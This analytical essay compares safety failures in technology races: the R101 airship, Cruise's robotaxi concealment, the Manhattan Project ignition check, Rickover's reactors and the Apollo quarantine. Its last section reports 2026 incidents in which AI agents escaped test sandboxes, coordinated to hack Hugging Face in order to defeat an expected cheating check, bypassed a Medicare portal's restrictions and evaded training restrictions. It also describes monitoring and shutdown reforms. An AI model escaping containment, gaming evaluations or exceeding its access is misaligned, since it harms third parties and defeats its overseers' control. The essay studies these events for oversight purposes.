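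Engineers and officials had serious doubts about the flight. Gratton argues that they softened these doubts each time they reported them to a superior, so that Thomson heard mild concern at most. Thomson reportedly said he would always rely on his officials' technical judgment, but this depended on them telling him what they thought.

They also had a recent warning about passengers. In 1928 an airliner crashed on a test flight from Croydon and killed four airline employees riding as passengers. The coroner recommended that test flights stop carrying passengers, and the state airline agreed. Two years later, Thomson and several other passengers boarded an airship that had not finished its trials.

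The R101 left on the evening of October 4 in worsening weather. Soon after 2 a.m. it went into a steep dive near Beauvais in northern France, leveled out briefly and dived again, according to The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry*. It hit the ground so slowly that the impact was probably survivable, but the hydrogen caught fire. The crash killed 48 of the 54 people aboard, including Thomson, the chief designer and the head of the airship works.

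Simon's inquiry concluded that the airship had suddenly lost hydrogen from the front, probably because the outer cover had torn. In *Control, Response and Crash of HMA R.101*, Lawton (2018) reworked the equations that government scientists had used for the inquiry and argues that the R101 was recovering from the loss of gas when a cable broke in the controls for its elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. A longer trial might not have exposed either fault, although flying fast in rough air would have put more strain on the cover and the controls.

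John Moore-Brabazon was one of Simon's two assessors. Later, as Lord Brabazon, he chaired the Air Registration Board when it recommended that the Comet return to service. In his private notes on the R101, he began a list of blame with the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure". He wanted someone on the Air Council, the ministry's governing body, who was independent enough to veto a project that was not technically ready. After the report came out, he congratulated Simon that they had "offended nobody" while still making the position clear.

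### Why the R100 went too

In 1926 the air minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the Empire's prime ministers that building two airships meant "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme". For some months after the crash, it seemed he might be right. In his May 1931 statement, MacDonald said that airships had neither failed nor proved themselves. He proposed to build no more for the time being but to keep the R100 for experiments, at a cost of up to £140,000 a year. Giving up airships and only keeping files on foreign ones would cost about £20,000. Hoare and Simon both supported the experiments.

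A committee on government spending had already advised ending airship development, and in August, as the Depression worsened, the cabinet did so. That December workers broke up the R100, flattened its frame with a steamroller and sold it for less than £600.

The R100 had an outer cover in poor condition and could not carry enough to make money, but the R101's crash had revealed nothing wrong with it. Building two airships protected the program against a bad design, but the two shared a customer, a base and some of their most experienced staff. MacDonald told the Commons that practically all of Britain's leading airship experts had died in the R101. He warned that if the remaining skilled workers dispersed, a later government would have to start again from nothing.

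The United States and Germany kept flying airships and could learn from the inquiry's public findings on the crash, but they did not necessarily do so. In April 1933 the US Navy's airship Akron flew low into bad weather and crashed into the sea, killing 73 of the 76 people aboard. Gratton considers this crash another failure to learn from recent history, and notes that the airship carried no life jackets.

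### Cruise and the San Francisco accident

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, ran driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in competition with Waymo, a sister company of Google. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and was preparing to expand to other cities. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's worst accident and wrote the fullest account of it, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

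On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped.

Just before the impact, the laser sensors the car used to locate collisions detected only her raised leg, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it usually pulled over out of traffic, which makes sense for a minor scrape. So it started again and dragged her about 20 feet.

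Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its executives became preoccupied with showing that a Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that Cruise's car had then dragged her, but the company kept showing reporters a video that left out the dragging.

Cruise also met several groups of officials that day. Its staff tried to play a 45-second video of the whole accident for the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but the internet connections were poor. The staff waited for these officials to ask about the dragging instead of mentioning it, and none of them asked. Only the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the video clearly and asked about the dragging. Cruise sent the federal regulator a copy of the video within hours, but left the dragging out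 of the written reports it filed one day and ten days after the accident.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and argued that a company was unlikely to send one regulator a video it was hiding from another. That argument is fair, but two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) notes that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation,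 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### A quick repair and a slow end

Cruise paused its driverless service in every city, and within about a month of the accident it recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles and developed software that would have kept the car still. Much of its senior leadership left, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a dedicated team deal with regulators and that a senior engineer and a lawyer approve every accident report.

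GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on December 10, 2024, after investing more than $10 billion. It cited the time and resources needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* reported that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not give the accident as a reason. But Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that Cruise had fallen behind while its cars were off the road and that Waymo was expanding into more cities.

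The accident therefore only partly explains the end of Cruise, just as the R101's crash only partly explains the end of British airships. Both programs were expensive, and it was not yet clear that either could make money. A disaster is probably much more dangerous to such a program than to one whose customer badly needs the result, as the US government needed submarines. De Havilland lost most of its market, but it still had buyers for a new Comet.

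Cruise left more behind than the R101 did. GM (2024) said it would combine Cruise's technical teams with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars. The federal regulator published Cruise's recall report, so Waymo could check whether its own cars might pull over with someone underneath. The public version of Exponent's analysis omits details that Cruise considered confidential, so a competitor could more easily recognize the fault than copy the solution.

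The DMV's order also warned every other operator that it could lose its permit over how it reported an accident. The California Public Utilities Commission demanded that Cruise explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to supply more data about collisions. Waymo still runs robotaxis in California, so the regulators still have an industry to oversee, and the Cruise case gave them a reason to ask it harder questions. No other company would remain to regulate after a failure that left nobody to learn from it.

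### Prevention or concealment

If one accident could end a program, its staff have a strong reason to prevent accidents, and also a reason to hide anything that might look like one. Both reasons seem to have influenced the staff at Cardington. Simon doubted that any structure in history had received as much scientific planning as the R101. In January 1929 a senior Air Ministry official had advised closing the experiment "at the earliest possible stage" if further flights showed no reasonable prospect of success. Staff who expected this had good reason to design carefully, and then to keep their doubts to themselves as the India flight approached. A finance official later said that funds for a successor, the R102, had been about to come through, so the staff may have worried too much about money.

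If admitting a fault costs a company $10 million, and hiding it costs nothing if nobody finds out but $100 million if somebody does, a company that cares only about money will hide the fault when the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. If regulators closed every company that had a serious accident, admitting a fault could cost nearly as much as being caught hiding it, so hiding it would make financial sense even when discovery was likely. Regulators can discourage concealment by treating honest reports more leniently and punishing false ones severely. The DMV's suspension of Cruise was partly a penalty of that kind, since the DMV imposed it three weeks after the accident and objected to what Cruise had left out.

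The calculation assumes that people weigh the odds. Cruise's staff had shown the whole video to three city departments, so they could hardly have expected to keep it from the DMV. Officials at Cardington and the Air Ministry apparently disliked bringing bad news to a powerful minister. Heavier penalties do little to overcome that reluctance. The veto that Moore-Brabazon wanted might have done more, because engineers could have taken their doubts to someone other than the minister, who was hoping to leave for India. The US Navy later built a similar veto into SUBSAFE.

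## Race-era programs that worked on safety before a disaster

Three American programs did serious safety work during a race, before the disaster they feared had happened. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hyman Rickover's naval reactor program held its part of a submarine to stricter standards than applied to the rest of the vessel. NASA built a laboratory to contain germs that astronauts might bring back from the Moon. Racing therefore doesn't always delay safety work until people die, but the efforts differed greatly in quality and in how much power they had over the programs they served.

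### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss an atomic bomb, which they feared Germany might build first. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. This is the closest historical precedent for a technology race in which the first failure could be irrecoverable.

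J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, traveled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled that they decided more experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile another physicist, Hans Bethe, had begun working on the problem. He found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), and both Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

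A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it produces energy faster than radiation removes it. Nuclei have positive charges and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei normally fuse only if they collide extremely fast, which requires an enormous temperature. Fusion then releases energy that can heat more air. But fast nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away without heating the next layer.

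The fullest surviving treatment is a secret report from August 1946, known as LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion. They then calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

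A factor above 1 means that the air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, so the reaction dies out. At lower temperatures, the factor was in the thousands. It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees.

That minimum is uncomfortably close to 1, but a bomb heats air only to millions of degrees. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, explains that a bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 meters through air before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region. By the essay's estimate, the first atomic bomb was about 100 million times too weak to heat a sphere of that radius enough.

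The report concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but left a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. It called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Pessimistic assumptions that allow for errors in known quantities can't allow for a process that nobody has thought of.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that security rules kept the experimenters from learning why anyone wanted the data. The results showed that nitrogen fused less readily than the earlier report had assumed, so the true margin was wider.

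### What the physicists knew before the test

Accounts differ on whether anyone did these calculations before Trinity, the first atomic test, in July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wrote that physicists did not show that ignition was impossible until after the test. Bethe said they had settled the question beforehand. He was speaking almost 50 years later, but other evidence supports him, including references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller that was never published.

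Teller was less certain than Bethe. He wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. They most likely did the essential calculation before Trinity, without measured reaction rates, and documented it more thoroughly afterward.

Bethe also recalled that in 1942 the group had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but this turned out to be very difficult. Some of the world's best physicists could therefore be badly wrong about a closely related question, though here they overestimated how easily fusion would start.

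Despite a popular story, there is little sign that the project agreed on a limit for the risk, though Compton may have had a personal one. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959 and reported that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats that figure, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that there was no chance of ignition at all. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energies, not a probability of disaster, and it is hard to see how anyone could have converted one into the other.

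The program would probably have stopped if the check had clearly shown that the bomb could kill everyone, because such a weapon would have been useless to its owners. Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He said this long after the war, and the timing of the check is stronger evidence. Teller raised the question before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, when giving up would have meant losing relatively little.

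An ambiguous answer would have been a harder test. Germany, the original rival, had surrendered two months before Trinity, yet the physicists did not wait for measured reaction rates. Bethe would have said there was no need. But AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that secrecy kept the decision within a small group, so few people were in a position to disagree with him. Bethe told Horgan that even Compton had not seen his calculations.

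In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist outside the project, wrote a letter raising the concern that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but warned that the public might turn against science if it learned that researchers had risked such a catastrophe on flimsy evidence. Officials forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

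Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently cited the Trinity test as a case of people who thought they might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that the physicists had answered that question before the test. The essay is closer to the truth than Zhao's comment, although Teller's letter suggests the physicists had more doubts at the time than the essay acknowledges.

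### Rickover's reactors

Naval Reactors, which Rickover set up in 1948 to develop nuclear propulsion, is unusually easy to compare with the rest of the Navy because its engineers worked on the same submarines, in the same shipyards and against the same Soviet rival. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Rickover had switched from brazed joints to welds in the reactor plant, and in pipes that passed through the reactor compartment, before the Thresher sank. He accepted the extra cost of welding, which the officials in charge of the other piping avoided.

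He was reacting to joints that had already failed on other submarines, so his decision was not pure foresight. But the whole Navy had the same warning, and he acted on it before a submarine was lost.

Rickover could act because he controlled both the standards and the work. Admiral Frank Bowman, a later director, described the arrangement to Congress after the Columbia shuttle accident (Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). The director is responsible for a reactor's research, design, construction, testing, operation, repair and disposal. He holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and helps choose the people who run the reactors.

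The program has its own training reactors, and operators must requalify throughout their careers. Inspectors audit the work, and the program expects staff at every level to raise concerns, including what Bowman called "gut feelings".

Much of this authority depended on Rickover, who ran the program for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the director's powers, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director now serves for eight years, longer than most political appointees who might want to hurry the work. NASA's safety staff had no such protection and came to depend on the shuttle program for money.

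Bowman told Congress that the program's ships had "unmatched safety and performance records". He was hardly a neutral judge, but the bigger problem is that such a record can leave out a reactor shutdown that endangers the ship. The Thresher's reactor may have shut down exactly as designed, which would not count as a reactor accident, but the shutdown left the submarine without propulsion. Its coolant pumps were running at high speed, a setting that was unreliable for a deep dive and probably contributed to the pumps stopping. Nobody told crews to use low speed until after the loss. Naval Reactors was responsible for the rules on pumps and shutdowns, so Rickover's program had protected the reactor better than it protected the submarine.

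Rickover's character and powers are only part of the explanation, because many officials would have been more careful with a new and obviously dangerous reactor than with familiar seawater pipes.

Rickover's responsibilities as director included certifying and testing each submarine's reactor. A bad inspection could delay a submarine, but it was unlikely to end nuclear propulsion, which he had spent his career promoting. His authority did not extend far beyond the reactor plant, so he could only warn other offices about the Thresher's ballast system.

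### A quarantine for the Moon

In 1960 a board of the National Academy of Sciences recommended precautions in case samples from the Moon carried living organisms. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that NASA took little notice. The astronomer Carl Sagan repeated the warning in 1962, and a senator asked about it the next year. The Public Health Service, which had the legal power to keep infectious diseases out of the country, applied the decisive pressure. In 1965 one of its officials told NASA that returning astronauts could not enter the United States unless NASA drastically changed its plans.

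Nobody could calculate the danger of lunar material in 1966, because nobody had yet examined a Moon rock. NASA's George Mueller told Congress that March that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million, and later that year he lowered his estimate to one in a billion. Congress paid for a laboratory anyway, because no member wanted to go on record against protecting the Earth. Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* describes this as a rare case of a government going to great lengths over a completely hypothetical threat to humanity.

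The Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston began as a plan for a clean room about ten feet square and grew into an 86,000-square-foot building. Congress approved $8.1 million for construction and NASA expected to spend another $7 million on special equipment, which together came to less than a tenth of one percent of Apollo's cost. Fast Company's *NASA's Apollo 11 moon quarantine was hiding a dangerous secret* puts the spending at well over $100 million, which is consistent with these figures once they are adjusted for inflation.

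The laboratory had to protect the samples from contamination from Earth and contain any lunar organisms. Staff would handle the rocks through gloves built into a vacuum chamber, and expose animals and plants to lunar material to see whether they fell ill. The astronauts would stay in isolation until three weeks after their first contact with moon dust. A converted travel trailer would hold them on the way from the recovery ship to Houston.

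The weakest part of the plan was the landing at sea. NASA had meant to lift the capsule onto a ship unopened. In October 1966 it learned that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas with the crew inside, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. The astronauts would therefore have to open the hatch while the capsule floated in the Pacific. The capsule would also vent cabin air at 10,000 feet on the way down. NASA rejected a filter because it would weigh 30 pounds, and its recovery staff warned that filtering the air after splashdown could dangerously overheat the cabin and raise its carbon dioxide.

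A committee that included health, agriculture and wildlife officials oversaw the quarantine. Its members had insisted on dropping the word "advisory" from its name, but in 1967 they agreed to take no action affecting the lunar program without a unanimous recommendation. NASA was a member, so it had a veto. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, complained that Apollo was moving too fast for the committee to stop and was brushing aside "inconvenient restraints".

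In a full rehearsal in March 1969, every laboratory in the building had at least one break in containment. The committee's chairman refused to certify the building without 22 changes. NASA brought in new managers and made improvements, but nobody reinspected the building to confirm that NASA had made all the changes. The last readiness certificate was signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down on July 24.

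### Leaks on Apollo 11

The astronauts put on isolation suits before leaving the capsule and later found seawater inside the suits, which had probably leaked. In Houston, a technician got moon dust on his hand when he picked up a film magazine. Gloves tore, and a leaking sterilizer sprayed four people. Carter counts six laboratory workers who had to go into quarantine. According to Scoles's *Cosmic luck*, the historian Dagomar Degroot searched NASA's archives for a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis* and found that 24 workers had been exposed.

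Degroot concluded that any lunar microbes would "in all probability" have infected the astronauts, escaped into the Pacific and broken out of the laboratory, as quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*. "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed," he wrote. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) had already called the quarantine a failure that would have released any lethal organisms into the Pacific and Houston. Degroot added evidence that NASA officials knew the quarantine would probably fail while assuring the public that it would work.

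Escaped lunar microbes would not necessarily have caused a catastrophe. *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* notes that they would have evolved apart from life on Earth, so they might have been unable to interact with human cells. The scientists who recommended the quarantine in 1964 doubted that any barrier could hold forever, and hoped to slow the microbes down until someone found a countermeasure.

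Even that hope conflicted with NASA's rule that saving lives came before quarantine. NASA planned to take an astronaut out of isolation if he became too ill for the laboratory to treat, so a dangerous infection was one of the most likely reasons to break the quarantine.

Degroot argues that managers put likely dangers to the astronauts ahead of an unlikely danger to everyone else. The Apollo 1 fire may have strengthened that preference. NASA had just lost a crew who could not get their hatch open in time, so it was unlikely to keep its next crews sealed in a hot capsule to guard against germs that most scientists did not believe existed.

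Many of the laboratory's staff did not believe in the quarantine measures either. They knew that the capsule had already been opened in the ocean. The National Research Council found that many breaches in Houston went unreported. After a glove tore during the Apollo 12 quarantine, some of the people exposed fled before guards arrived.

The quarantine could not have stopped the first landing, because its tests began only after the astronauts returned. If the laboratory had found a dangerous organism, NASA would have extended the isolation. In the worst case, armed guards would have sealed the building and workers might have buried it under dirt and concrete, but the organism would probably have reached the Pacific by then.

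### Conditions for early safety work

The three programs had different reasons for acting early:

| | Atmospheric ignition | Naval Reactors | Lunar quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people calculate the danger? | Largely, from known physics | Partly, from tests and earlier failures | No |
| Who pushed for the work? | The project's own physicists | Rickover | Outside scientists, health officials and Congress |
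| Did it slow the program? | Hardly at all | Somewhat, because welding took longer | Very little, since NASA refused the most disruptive measures |
| Could a bad result have stopped the program? | Probably, if it was clear and came early | It could delay a submarine | Almost certainly not |

Congress funded the lunar laboratory based on odds that were little more than guesses, so calculation was not necessary to get money. It mattered more for settling arguments. The physicists could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen would fuse and show that even this was too low to ignite the atmosphere. Biologists had no such limit for what an unknown organism might do, so NASA could bargain over every precaution.

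The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He calculates the danger at about 90 percent. The comparison is less helpful than the name suggests because AI researchers have no equivalent of the known forces between nuclei, so such an estimate may be closer to Mueller's odds on moon germs than to LA-602.

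Whether a safety measure would delay the program seems to have mattered more than how much money it took. NASA agreed to an expensive building in Houston, but not to a 30-pound filter on the capsule. The ignition check didn't delay the bomb, because a few theorists could do it while everyone else kept working. Of the three programs, only Rickover's repeatedly imposed delays on a race and won, and he had the authority to insist on them. All three were government-funded, so none could lose customers to a more careless competitor, as a private AI company might.

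For bringing samples back from Mars, the National Research Council advised NASA to use a simpler laboratory and a plan without gaps that staff would take seriously. It also said that managers should not be able to overrule protection of the Earth for operational convenience. NASA could learn these lessons from a failed safeguard without a disaster because there was nothing alive on the Moon.

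## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what developers changed

NASA's lunar quarantine leaked, but there were no lunar organisms to escape. In 2026 several companies also failed to contain AI systems they were testing, and some of the systems that got out broke into other organizations' computers. Nobody died, so these incidents are a test of whether developers in a race will reform after failures much milder than the Comet crashes or the Apollo 1 fire.

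The systems were agents, AI models that work through long tasks on their own by running code, searching the web and using other software.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. To see the models' full abilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards its products use, and it relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the exercises turned out to be unintentionally impossible.

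The agents got onto the internet anyway. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research network, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

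The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, attributed roughly 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, in a summary with the same title.

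The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any of them, but they expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who cheated. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find a way around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

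### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- **May 8:** An agent that could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet and failed.
- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed this and saw agents leaving messages for one another.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
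- **July 4–5:** Agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again.

BOAC made a similar decision in 1954 when it returned its modified Comets to service. It lost another one sixteen days later. OpenAI knew more than BOAC did, because its responders had found a real weakness and fixed it. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not realized that the agents were working together. The fix closed one weakness while hundreds of agents were looking for others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

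The June alert was an especially useful near miss because it flagged the same behavior in the same test two weeks before the attack, but no one stopped the test in response. People also had a way to check the Thresher's pipe joints, but they gave up because checking took too long. In its report, OpenAI does not say whether the responders were worried about delay or thought the activity was harmless.

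Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and by July 20 they had connected it to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21, ten days after the attack began.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but monitoring improved after an attack should be able to catch that same attack. An unfamiliar escape in September was a harder test.

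### Slower disclosures

In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The Medicare delay was about three months, compared with ten days for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, which made OpenAI's part in it hard to keep quiet, and slow detection may explain some of the Medicare delay. Cruise, the robotaxi company, lost its permit three weeks after an accident partly because it had not told a regulator everything. A company that discovers an agent has broken into a government website faces a similar temptation to delay disclosure, especially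 if nobody else has noticed.

In August, Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic had admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, TechSpot reported.

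In October Anthropic also reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it took about two months to detect and report the false tip.

METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was unusually large, but agents that cheated or left their test environments were a familiar problem by July.

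### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI had made a smaller correction before it knew about the Hugging Face incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on July 20, describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model designed for long tasks after failures that its usual tests had not caught. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

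OpenAI announced the larger response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards.

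It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack caused the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. The other reason was Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI says took no part in the attack. On August 7, the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds. The framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

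So the pause was partly anticipatory, because OpenAI had written the rule before any model triggered it. A company might prefer to present a pause as planned policy rather than a reaction to its own mistake, but OpenAI gave both reasons in its August announcement. There is no good way to tell how long it would have paused for Astra alone.

The attack contributed more to the expansion of monitoring. Before July, OpenAI monitored agents only in the work it considered riskiest, and it did not fully cover the hacking tests. Its new system scans a model's internal activity as the model runs and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work.

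### An alarm without a stop

On September 20 a research model got around an internet restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

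This incident was a fairly clean test of the August reforms. Detection time had fallen from days to minutes. Containment failed again, and so did the equipment for stopping a run, which the company had not yet made reliable. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff also took far longer than the 30 minutes the new rules allowed.

OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on October 1. It decided to abandon the model involved and train a new one from scratch. The later changes address what had gone wrong on September 20 fairly directly. The main changes at both companies were:

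| Date in 2026 | Change | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–25 | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, then the research model behind most of the attack | All training and use of that model and models derived from it |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Its latest models intended for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced wider monitoring | Reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra |
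| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI halted its most advanced work | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI proposed safety cases | Early guidelines for frontier training |
| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access | Its internal evaluations |
| October 23 | OpenAI described its new offline environment | Frontier training and evaluation |
| November 18 | OpenAI set out safeguards and reviews by stage | Research, use by its own staff, and release |
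| By November 22 | OpenAI could halt a model's output within 35 seconds | Research work that runs models |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. The proposal does not yet go as far as SUBSAFE, under which a submarine cannot sail as certified without the right records.

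OpenAI had its strongest models attack the offline environment's new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between separate tasks. It is better for a company to find such weaknesses itself before training resumes, as the Navy's auditors found complacency in SUBSAFE before another submarine sank. The results also suggest that nobody should expect the barriers to hold forever.

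The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the central system that stops the work should keep running when other systems fail, and should stop the models if it fails itself. A separate safeguard relates more closely to the September failure. The work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet during training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

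### What outsiders have confirmed

METR's team independently established much of what the agents did in July, but it did not check whether OpenAI's repairs worked. Greenblatt notes that the team's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-ins and the planned fixes. The team looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, so it did not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

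OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the July attack, and worked with the maker of the faulty software to test its patches. The public evidence for the changes that followed, including the offline environment and the 35-second halt, is mostly OpenAI's own description. Its admission that the September shutdown failed is easier to believe, because the company had little reason to invent it.

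The investigation was also small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, while about 1,500 people supported the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

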